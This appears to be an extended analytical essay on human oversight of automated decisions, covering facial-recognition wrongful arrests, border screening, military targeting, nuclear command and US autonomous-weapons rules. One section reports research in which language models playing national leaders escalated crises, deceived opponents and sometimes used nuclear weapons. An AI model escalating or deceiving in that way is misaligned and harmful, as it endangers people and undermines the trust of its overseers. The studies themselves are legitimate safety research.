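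As with Maven's yellow boxes, a higher threshold reduces false matches but also misses more real ones. In 2024 the National Physical Laboratory found that the database's algorithm produced more false matches for some demographic groups. Police chiefs raised the threshold, then lowered it the same month after officers complained of losing matches, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that the higher setting had cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56 to 14 percent.

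An operator then compares the faces and passes any match to an investigator, who is supposed to corroborate it before a stop, an arrest or a warrant request. An officer who agrees that the faces look alike adds little evidence, because the software chose the candidate for that resemblance. Phone records, fingerprints or proof that the suspect was at work would be independent evidence.

### What the human check consisted of

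Police in the United States often skip this last step. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined 23 police departments whose records were detailed enough and found that 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of those arrests broke the department's own rules.

Yu and Wessler count 14 publicly known cases in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union. The Policing Project at New York University counts at least 16. Neither count can be used to calculate an error rate, because few departments record their searches and many defendants never learn that a search was made.

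In the St. Louis area, detectives ran a blurry image of an attacker in a hood and surgical mask through facial recognition software, which listed Christopher Gatlin among the possible matches. The detectives showed six photographs to the victim, whose brain injury had left him with almost no memory of the attack. He first pointed to another man, and a detective prompted him until he picked Gatlin. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. The lead detective later agreed in court that this was not a reliable way to identify a suspect.

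Trained examiners can still misidentify people. In Detroit, a trained state examiner wrongly picked Robert Williams out of hundreds of photographs and explained that she "loved his facial hair growth pattern". The city settled for $300,000 and agreed to require independent evidence before officers seek a warrant.

Maryland detectives compared two photographs of Kimberlee Williams by eye and thought they looked similar. She lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, but she spent six months in jail. Yu and Wessler write that social media posts tagged with her location would have cleared her.

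Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in custody in a bank fraud case from Fargo, North Dakota, though part of that time also involved unrelated probation violations. A neighbouring force had run a facial-recognition search on the photograph from a fake identity card. According to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*, Fargo detectives wrongly assumed that the force had also checked the bank's surveillance pictures. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* reports that she alleges in her lawsuit that the neighbouring force declined to bring charges on the same match because nobody had corroborated it.

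Jason Vernau's case is more unusual because the software correctly identified him as the man in the Miami bank's video. He was cashing a legitimate cheque, and the bank had sent police the wrong clip. As with the vehicle Maven detected in Barisha, a correct identification did not show what the person was doing.

Police can give a facial recognition match more weight than better evidence. A Florida man named Dillon told police he had been more than 300 miles from the crime, but they used the match to reject his alibi, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*.

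In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss Alain Vizcay Osorio's suit against a detective in Florence over a wrongful arrest based on a face recognition match. The judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge also denied the detective immunity at this stage. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case has not gone to trial. The Washington Post had already found four uncorroborated arrests in Florence. The local prosecutor defended letting officers use "common sense".

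### Does the machine's answer change what people see?

Comparing unfamiliar faces is hard even without a machine's influence. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave people candidate lists from a system that screens Australian passport applications. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, though specially trained examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate.

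In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed participants pairs of faces labelled as the same person or as different people, with some of the labels wrong. Across three experiments, participants were less accurate on the wrongly labelled pairs.

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces, with or without a label giving an earlier decision. The labels moved ratings by a full step on the scale and changed how much similarity people required before calling a pair a match, but did not change how well they could tell matching from non-matching pairs. The effect was the same whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a person, although the volunteers said they trusted people less.

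An officer in this position may look carefully and still demand less resemblance than she would have without the label, so telling her to concentrate wouldn't fix the problem. Hiding the software's ranking or mixing its candidate with equally similar strangers might. A 2012 fingerprint study described by the Washington Post found a related effect, with examiners more likely to declare a false match for prints at the top of a computer's list.

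These volunteers could not phone an employer or check a bank record, so the experiments measure only visual comparison. In several of the American cases, the human check was also only a visual comparison.

### Live cameras in Britain

Thirteen of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used live face recognition in March 2026. London's Metropolitan Police, the heaviest user, says the technology has contributed to more than 3,000 arrests since 2024, according to UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London*.

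| Force and period | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 2025 | Over 3.5 million | 1,010 | About 3,500 |
| Hampshire and Isle of Wight, year to October 2026 | 406,001 | 26 | About 15,600 |
| Suffolk, August 2026 | 82,590 | 4 | About 20,600 |
| British Transport Police trial | Over 500,000 | None directly | – |

The London figures come from South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*, and those for Hampshire and Suffolk from Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. Two of Suffolk's four arrests happened during a deployment that produced no alerts. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the railway trial cost £320,000 and produced one false match. The forces use different watchlists in different places, so the last column is a poor basis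 for comparing their software.

False alerts from live facial recognition are rare. The Metropolitan Police had 12 in 2025, according to its *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. For the year to September 2025 it reported ten, or 0.0003 percent of more than three million faces scanned, alongside 962 arrests. Someone an officer has just stopped would care more about the share of alerts that are false. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch said that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. With 962 arrests, that implies roughly 2,000 alerts or more. About one in 200 alerts would then have been false, which is still a low rate.

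The BBC also reports that officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged and spoke to the other six for under five minutes. Some of the four may have disappeared into the crowd, so the figures don't show that officers caught four errors by looking. But an officer in the street can ask for a name or a bank card and get information from outside the system within a minute.

For human review to correct a false match, the officer has to believe the evidence against it. In February 2024, facial recognition cameras matched Shaun Thompson to a watchlist picture of his brother. Officers held him even though he showed identity documents, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. The High Court dismissed his challenge to the police force's policy on the technology in April 2026.

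Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. The force says the imbalance is not statistically significant, but that depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5.5 percent of the time, compared with about 0.2 percent if 30 percent were. The makeup of the watchlist also matters, because a false alert occurs when a passer-by resembles someone on it.

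The alert counts also omit wanted people whom the cameras missed. Testers can only measure these misses by putting volunteers on a watchlist and sending them past the cameras, much like seeding a targeting queue with known errors. The National Physical Laboratory did this in 2023 and found the software recognised 89 percent of the volunteers.

Searches of stored images get less public attention than live cameras and have weaker controls. British police run more than 300,000 of these searches a year. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, from the police inspectorate HMICFRS, warned in November 2026 that some less experienced investigators didn't understand that they had to corroborate a match. A match does not count as evidence of identification, but roughly a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this. Forces are supposed to audit 1 percent of their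 search records. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that two forces audited the correct number, ten audited more, and 22 sent in incomplete returns or none.

### Borders and visas

An automated passport gate has an easier task than a database search because it compares the traveller with one photograph instead of millions. If the gate wrongly rejects a traveller, the delay is normally a few minutes while an officer repeats the check at a desk, but a false acceptance may go unnoticed.

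The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), which screens visitors who don't need a visa, can approve applications automatically but cannot refuse them. Under the EU's 2018 regulation, software compares each application with police and migration databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators, and issues the authorisation if nothing matches. If there is a match, staff at a central unit check whether it really concerns the applicant. If it does, or if they are still unsure, officials in a member state review the case by hand. Those officials must assess each risk individually and may never decide automatically because of a risk indicator.

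Officials reviewing a hit must refuse the application if the passport is on the EU's list of stolen documents or the applicant is under an entry ban. They can correct a mistaken identity but not question the ban. A heavy workload could also make the reviews less thorough. If 30 million people apply in a year and 5 percent produce a hit, officials will have about 4,100 cases to review a day.

The design of an approval form can matter as much as the rule requiring human approval. Privacy International obtained documents about a British Home Office tool that recommends immigration cases for enforcement. The Guardian reported in 2024 that officials could accept a recommendation with one click but had to write an explanation to reject it, so rejecting took longer.

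Much less is known about the American use of AI to select visas for revocation. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders to find apparent supporters of Hamas. The department has not published an error rate or described what its officials check. Suppose 100 of 50,000 students support Hamas, and the software flags 90 of them and 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 589 students, 499 of them wrongly. Deciding whether a post shows support is also a matter of judgment, so officials might disagree about which flags were errors.

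AI may also have played a smaller part than the report suggested. In a lawsuit over the revocations, a Homeland Security official testified that analysts had reviewed more than 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a website that profiles critics of Israel.

### Checkpoints in the West Bank

Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) describes Red Wolf, a face-recognition system at Israeli checkpoints in Hebron. Cameras scan Palestinians as they enter and compare them with a database that holds only Palestinians. The soldier sees a colour that indicates whether to let the person through, question them or detain them. Amnesty says the system can refuse passage to someone it has no record of, and that it adds new faces without consent. Soldiers use a related phone app, Blue Wolf, to photograph and look up people in the street.

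Amnesty's account of Red Wolf relies partly on soldiers' testimony to Breaking the Silence, and the army has not published how the system works or how often it is wrong. According to this account, the soldier still decides, but bases the decision on a colour shown without reasons. A traveller rejected by an airport gate can show his passport at a desk, but a Hebron resident whom Red Wolf doesn't recognise may be unable to get home, and a soldier who lets him through has to go against the result on the screen.

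### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. For remote biometric identification, which includes searching a crowd or a database for a face, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately.

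Separate checking matters because, if each reviewer wrongly accepts one false match in five and their errors are independent, both will accept only one in 25. But two people comparing the same pair of photographs will often make the same mistake, and the Act doesn't require either of them to find new evidence at this step. Another provision does forbid police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of such a search.

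The EU AI Act's two-person rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Those are the fields where a false match is most likely to lead to detention. The rule also doesn't cover one-to-one checks such as passport gates. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover targeting software or an intelligence agency's watchlist. It does apply if a police force uses the same software on ordinary crime.

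Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this class of high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) compares 41 such policies with research on how people use algorithms. Green argues that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, because they fail to spot the algorithm's errors and often override it when it is right. He concludes that policies relying on human oversight give false reassurance, help agencies adopt flawed tools and shift the blame to the officials who use them. He would require an agency to show with evidence, before using an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that people can oversee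 it, and then to submit this case to public review.

The British database fits his account closely. After the laboratory found bias in the algorithm, the government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* said that police were confident their training and procedures protected the public from it. The inspectorate later found that investigators didn't always get the training they needed. In January 2026, after making their own visual assessment, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes and held him for nearly ten hours.

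Some legal scholars think Green asks too narrow a question. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that people do jobs besides correcting errors, such as explaining a decision, treating the person it affects with dignity and answering for it. These jobs are a good reason to keep an official in a visa decision, but they don't help someone the official wrongly refuses. An agency should say which of them it wants the official to do.

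Laux (2024), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated and proposes safeguards such as requiring them to justify their decisions, having them decide collectively and limiting their terms. Like Green, Laux wants someone to check the overseers.

Green's first claim seems too general for street stops, where an officer can ask a man his name and let him go. It is much more convincing for an investigator who has only two photographs. Detroit's rule addresses that case without relying on anyone's visual judgement, because a judge or defence lawyer can ask what the independent evidence was.

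## What moves a decision to the next stage, and what has stopped it

Detroit's rule made it harder for police to act on a machine's answer alone. Most of the other changes described so far gave machines a larger role, moving them from advice to proposals or from proposals to action. Six pressures account for most of these changes: short reaction times, large volumes of work, jammed radio links, staff shortages, a good accuracy record and fear of rivals. The evidence that these pressures changed what armies and agencies do is much stronger for some than for others.

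### Six pressures

Reaction time has the clearest effect, which is why navies let their last-line defensive guns fire by themselves. It is a much weaker reason to automate an attack when the attacker chooses the pace. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, described the opening assault on Iran as nearly double the scale of the one on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Some of the targets, such as mobile launchers, might have escaped during a long review, but a building on a prepared list would still have been there the next day.

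Organisations facing a large volume of work more often reduce what the approver has to check than remove the approver. Israel, for example, cut the human intelligence needed to validate a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one, though the decision was still formally approval-based. The European Union handled volume differently in its travel authorisation system, by letting software approve applications but not refuse them. Military planners can also create the volume themselves by aiming for a set number of targets in a set time. A report on Britain's planned Digital Targeting Web, a network linking sensors to weapons, warns that this "risks excising" human judgement, according to UK Defence Journal.

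Drones in Ukraine have taken over functions from pilots because of jamming, and Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) connects jamming to the drones' growing ability to choose targets. One Ukrainian drone, the Saker Scout, looks for infantry and 47 preset categories of military equipment, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. But jamming can also make an autonomous drone more dangerous. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the newspaper that the Latvian military had discussed another theory, that the drones locked on to the wrong facility by themselves, possibly after jamming confused them.

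The effect of staff shortages is harder to establish, and there is little evidence of a state removing an approver mainly because it couldn't find one. South Korea's sentry gun may be an example, if it can fire without an order. The Pentagon's shortage of civilian-harm staff is not, because it was deliberate. But when one operator has to look after more drones, she must leave more of the decisions to their software, as the Russian magazine *Expert* points out. Commanders also value machines because they don't get tired. The head of the Royal Air Force argued this in the Telegraph in November 2026, adding that AI doesn't black out in a tight turn.

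A good accuracy record can lead commanders to drop checks, and Gaza provides the best-documented case. According to +972 Magazine, the army authorised sweeping use of Lavender after staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets by hand and found that it was right about 90 percent of the time. The IDF disputes the magazine's account of Lavender. The 90 percent figure applied to the cut-off score in use at the time, so commanders could no longer rely on it if they later lowered the score to get more names. The sample's size was a smaller problem, since even 300 people would give a margin of error of only about 3.4 percentage points.

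Countries fear their rivals partly because of secrecy. Satellite images can show an enemy's tanks but not whether a drone's software is set to wait for approval, so each side may assume the worst about the other. The UK government's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) calls spending on AI a "strategic necessity to outpace adversaries" and gives autonomous systems more than £5 billion over four years. So far this fear has mostly changed budgets and plans. It may also lead countries to overestimate what they would lose by keeping people who approve decisions. RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare* finds that AI and automation have mattered less to Ukraine's successes than connecting its systems and data.

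### When removing the approver looks worthwhile

These pressures affect a comparison that can be written as a simple condition. Delegating a decision looks worthwhile when

(p_m − p_h) × L_e < q × L_d

Here p_m is the chance of a wrongful action if the machine acts alone, and p_h is the chance if a person checks first. L_e is the loss from a wrongful action. The chance that the opportunity passes while waiting for the person is q, and L_d is the loss if it does. The left side is the average loss the check prevents, and the right side is the average loss from waiting.

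The numbers in this example of the strike on the truck are invented. The machine alone would be wrong 5 percent of the time and a person's check would reduce this to 3 percent, so p_m is 0.05 and p_h is 0.03. A wrongful strike does ten times as much harm as a missed launcher, so L_e is 10 and L_d is 1. Waiting for the check loses the launcher 30 percent of the time. On average, the check prevents 0.2 units of harm but causes 0.3 through delay, so delegating looks better.

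| Invented case | p_m | p_h | q | Harm the check prevents | Loss from waiting | Looks better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Delegating |
| Approver catches almost nothing | 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.3 | Delegating |
| Approver has a second source | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Keeping the check |
| Approver answers faster | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Keeping the check |

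The condition shows only whether the existing check is worth its delay. If a headquarters gives its approvers 20 seconds per target and no evidence except the machine's, as in the second row, they will catch almost no mistakes, p_h will be nearly as high as p_m, and removing them will seem to have no downside. An official could present this as proof that human approval is pointless, but the check is worth keeping in the third row, which uses the same software and the same truck. Before using the condition to remove approvers, a commander would have to find out how well they could do with better evidence, or how much sooner they could answer.

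The estimates also depend on who makes them. Civilians bear most of L_e, while the commander who estimates it bears much of L_d. An army under fire will tend to raise its estimate of L_d, the loss from waiting, and nobody from the village beside the road is there to argue for a higher L_e.

The condition also leaves out valid targets that approvers wrongly refuse, which are a further drawback of the check. Nor does it include the value of having someone who can explain the decision and answer for it afterwards. A commander who set the engagement limits can answer for those limits, but she may not know why the munition selected a particular truck.

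It also treats each action separately, although machine errors often occur together. Twenty approvers will probably misjudge different trucks on different days. But if a software update makes one model of bus look like a launcher, every munition with that update can make the same mistake on the same afternoon, even if the average error rate for the year is still 5 percent.

Escalation is the most serious omission because it means L_e isn't fixed. Latvia belongs to NATO and supports Ukraine, so it had good reasons to treat the strike on its oil facility as an accident. If a Russian drone had hit the facility by mistake, NATO might have taken it for a deliberate attack. The loss would have depended on how another government interpreted the strike, which no test of the drone could have measured.

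### What American and British officials plan

The revised American targeting doctrine of April 2026 says that humans initiate actions today but envisages future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. For a weapon, that would mean moving from the approval-based stage to supervised autonomy, where the action goes ahead unless a person intervenes. The doctrine also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

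It isn't clear how much this changes. "Initiates actions" could mean firing a missile, but also redirecting a camera or drafting a list of options, which the Pentagon's Agent Network is already meant to do. The passage appears in a new chapter on the future of targeting and doesn't authorise any particular weapon. The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. Its appendix on the history of automation in targeting warns that automation can't replace human thinking.

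The Pentagon says that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This assurance describes the present, so it doesn't contradict a plan for the future, and it leaves the Pentagon to decide which decisions are critical. President Trump had said in early April that he wouldn't allow AI to make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America (2026). He called it "a decision that a president has to make", which might be true of a nuclear launch but not of most of the 13,000 strikes in Iran. CNN reports that American law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but sets no explicit limit on where they may use AI in the process.

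The Financial Times reported in 2026 that British ministers were re-examining whether humans must always choose targets. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop but that Britain needed to be able to remove the human when required, "because our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Two years earlier, the UK government had told the United Nations that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. It defined these as weapons that operate without "context appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility.

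Carns insisted that his view fitted existing policy. He may have been right, because the policy doesn't specify when a human must be involved, and an officer who sets the area and target type before launch is involved in some sense. Carns pointed out that some British missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. The proposal would therefore matter most if it allowed this for more kinds of weapon or in places with more civilians.

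Britain has not announced any decision to drop the requirement. Carns was no longer armed forces minister by 6 July, when Louise Sandher-Jones answered in that role, according to Hansard's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2026). UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness, has since told Parliament that the use of weapons that detect, select and engage targets must provide for human involvement.

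Britain is buying software for the step between detecting a target and striking it. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports that in January 2026 the Ministry of Defence chose 26 companies to develop decision software for the army's Asgard targeting programme. In the ministry's example of the Digital Targeting Web, relayed by POST, a ship detects drones approaching a base and human "deciders" at a headquarters confirm the threat. In August the prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). Better decision software would lower p_m and make it easier to argue that the deciders only add delay.

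### Nuclear weapons

No nuclear-armed state has publicly given a machine the power to order a launch, which suggests that short reaction times are not enough to produce delegation. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine could take less than half that. After officers have detected an attack, checked it and briefed the president, he might have under ten minutes to decide.

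The delegation condition explains some of this restraint. L_e is the loss from starting a nuclear war by mistake, which is so large that even a tiny difference between p_m and p_h can justify keeping a person in the decision. Waiting is also less dangerous than the short flight times suggest, at least for countries with missile submarines at sea. A surprise attack might destroy the missiles on land, but the submarines would survive and could retaliate hours or days later.

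The best-known false alarm shows how a person can catch a system's error. On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow when a satellite system reported one American missile launch, then four more. He told his superiors that the alarm was false. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar had detected nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

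Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm, so the popular claim that he saved the world assumes they would all have believed it. He later said he had been only about half sure the alarm was false. But he had information from outside the satellite system and understood how that system could go wrong. An officer who saw only the word "launch" and a high confidence score would have had much less reason to doubt the alarm. Petrov's superiors later reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log.

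The Soviet Union came closer to automation with Perimeter, a system for retaliating after an attack had killed the country's leaders. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers and designers, many of whom the journalist David Hoffman interviewed for *The Dead Hand* (2009). Perimeter entered service in the mid-1980s, and the leadership could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the military command, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles.

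According to Hoffman, Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version, but the leadership rejected it. The version they built still delegated a great deal, because it left the final decision to junior officers who would have known little except what the sensors reported. Automating part of the process may also have reduced the pressure on leaders to act quickly. Valery Yarynich, who worked on the system, argued that a leader who was sure of retaliation could wait to see whether a warning was real.

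Several governments have since promised to keep humans in control. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement wasn't a treaty and included no means of verification. Britain has committed to "human political control" of its arsenal. A House of Lords committee had asked the government to go further and specifically ban AI in nuclear command, control and communications, according to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI*. Political control over the final decision would still allow AI to interpret the warning the prime minister acts on.

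American policy used to cover that earlier step. Guidance issued with National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's 2024 policy on AI, barred agencies from using AI to remove a human from "actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on starting or ending nuclear use. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the memorandum Trump issued in June 2026 rescinded the earlier one "and associated guidance". That apparently removed the ban, although *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes it as current policy. The policies that agencies must write under the new memorandum could restore the ban.

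Congress's statement of policy in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 survived, because a president can't repeal a statute by memorandum. Under that policy, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in executing the president's nuclear decisions. The statute sets no penalty, and its clearest protection applies after the president has decided. Petrov's job was to inform the decision beforehand. Replacing the American officers who do similar work with a machine would have broken the 2024 rule, but it's less certain that it would conflict with the statute.

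### Language models in simulated crises

To study what AI systems would do with this kind of power, researchers have had language models play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had copies of the same model run eight simulated countries, and repeated this with five models. All five escalated, sometimes unpredictably, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. The model most inclined to do so hadn't been trained to follow instructions or avoid harmful answers.

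Payne (2026), a strategy scholar at King's College London, used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, then chose a public signal and an action that didn't have to match it. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models often deceived each other. None chose to surrender or make concessions, and when they were losing, they at most reduced the level of violence.

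Computer Weekly reported in a headline that AI chose nuclear escalation in 95 percent of simulated crises. The figure is the share of games, 20 of 21, in which at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meant for the battlefield. It isn't the share of individual decisions, and all-out nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games but escalated sharply as a known deadline approached. If real systems behaved similarly, the short deadlines that make delegation attractive would also make those systems more dangerous.

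These results can't provide a value for p_m. There were only twenty-one games, the models had only the information in the prompts, and they may have treated the crisis as a story or a contest to win. The rules also included accidents that escalated an action beyond what the player intended. Payne's games had no human players for comparison, and people also use nuclear weapons in war games. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 214 national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but differed on particular actions and were sometimes more aggressive.

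Developers have since replaced all these models, and newer ones could be either more cautious or better at finding reasons to strike. The experiments still give reason to doubt that a model will choose the safe option in a crisis by default. They tested models as leaders, though governments are more likely to use them as advisers. A president would probably resist an adviser that openly recommended a nuclear strike, but would find it harder to resist a summary that made an ambiguous warning sound certain.

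### When states took autonomy back

States have sometimes moved decisions back to people. In the 1980s the US Navy had an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that could fly beyond the horizon and search for a Soviet warship. The navy withdrew it in the 1990s. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) reports that officers hadn't been confident about what the missile would find, since a merchant ship might have sailed into the area. The Soviet navy was also no longer a threat by then, so the US Navy may have withdrawn the missile as much because it no longer needed it as because of concerns about autonomy.

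The 2003 restrictions on Patriot are a clearer case, because they followed directly from the deaths of allied aircrew. The New Orleans police chief paused automated face-recognition alerts in April 2025 while her department checked whether they broke a city ordinance. The Washington Post had been investigating the system, which sent matches from private cameras to officers' phones.

In both cases, the people affected had some influence over the force using the machine. The US Air Force could protect its own pilots, and residents of New Orleans had an ordinance and a newspaper. The families in Minab had no such influence. After the strike on the school, Palantir added a check to Maven, and the Pentagon kept using the system.

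Anti-personnel landmines are the largest reversal, for those who count them as autonomous weapons. A mine explodes under whoever steps on it, without anyone's approval, and can do so decades after the war has ended. More than 160 states gave them up under the 1997 Ottawa Convention, after campaigners drew attention to the civilian victims and many officers came to doubt that the mines were worth having. After Russia invaded Ukraine, five states that border Russia left the convention between December 2025 and February 2026: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland.

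## National rules, weapons reviews and testing

The United States never joined the landmine convention, and its main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, doesn't cover mines either. The directive sets out a procedure for deciding which autonomous weapons the Pentagon may build and field. People often mistake it for a ban, or for a rule that a human must be in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that the 2012 version was neither, and the 2023 text doesn't use the phrase "in the loop". According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision made the procedure easier to follow, with a flowchart and an advisory working group, but added no major new limits.

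### Who approves an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before fielding, when troops receive it. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three at both stages. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the same approvals.

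The Department of Defense exempts four groups from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to work autonomously;
- supervised systems that defend a base, or a ship or vehicle with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment and not people;
- supervised systems that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft, on the same condition about targets;
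- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, which could include jamming, against equipment.

Exempt weapons still need tests, trained operators and a legal review, and officials must record why the exemption applies. For the other autonomous weapons, the senior officials must verify the following points.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Tests or trials have demonstrated this with the real interface, training and doctrine |
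| Time and area | The weapon will finish within the intended limits, stop, or get more operator input | No separate item |
| Risks to non-targets | The design and planned use account for them | No separate item, but testing must reflect the consequences of an unintended attack |
| Testing | Plans exist | Testing has assessed performance in realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures |
| Later changes | No separate item | Staff monitor for changes in data, use and surroundings, and can reprogram the weapon quickly |
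| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished the full review |

None of these points includes a number. The department defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and leaves officials to decide what is acceptable for each weapon. This is reasonable for weapons as different as a torpedo and a quadcopter. But an outsider who learns that a drone passed can't tell whether it attacks the wrong vehicle once in a thousand times or once in twenty.

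### A defensive gun and a drone that hunts trucks

A gun on a crewed ship might fire automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can stop it. This gun is exempt because it is supervised, protects the people on board, targets equipment and faces attacks that leave little time to respond. It would lose the exemption if the navy mounted it at a gate to shoot people climbing the fence, or used it to attack passing boats.

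The equipment condition doesn't guarantee that the target is unoccupied. A fighter jet is presumably equipment even with a crew in it, so the exemption could cover a battery like Patriot, even though Patriot batteries shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18 in 2003.

The munition that a commander sends over a ten-kilometre square to find rocket launchers is not exempt, because it selects targets and isn't defending anything nearby. Before development, the officials would have to check that it stops after its two hours. They would also have to examine how it handles civilian traffic, and might approve it for use over empty desert but not over a busy road.

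Retraining the munition to attack fuel tankers as well would require two new reviews if the change made it "substantially" different from what the officials had approved. The same test applies to changes in algorithms, missions, surroundings and expected countermeasures. The directive doesn't define "substantially". Because the service that owns the weapon has to submit it for review, a programme office that wants to avoid delay can be the first to judge whether a change is substantial. The office may ask the working group for advice but doesn't have to.

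A drone with the same airframe but no autonomous mode would need no senior review if an operator had to pick each truck.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need if one of the reviewing officials asks. The directive doesn't define urgency or put an expiry date on the waiver. The duties to test the weapon and review its legality remain, but the senior officials no longer have to verify that they have been met. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a legislative provision that would at least require the defense secretary to give notice of waivers.

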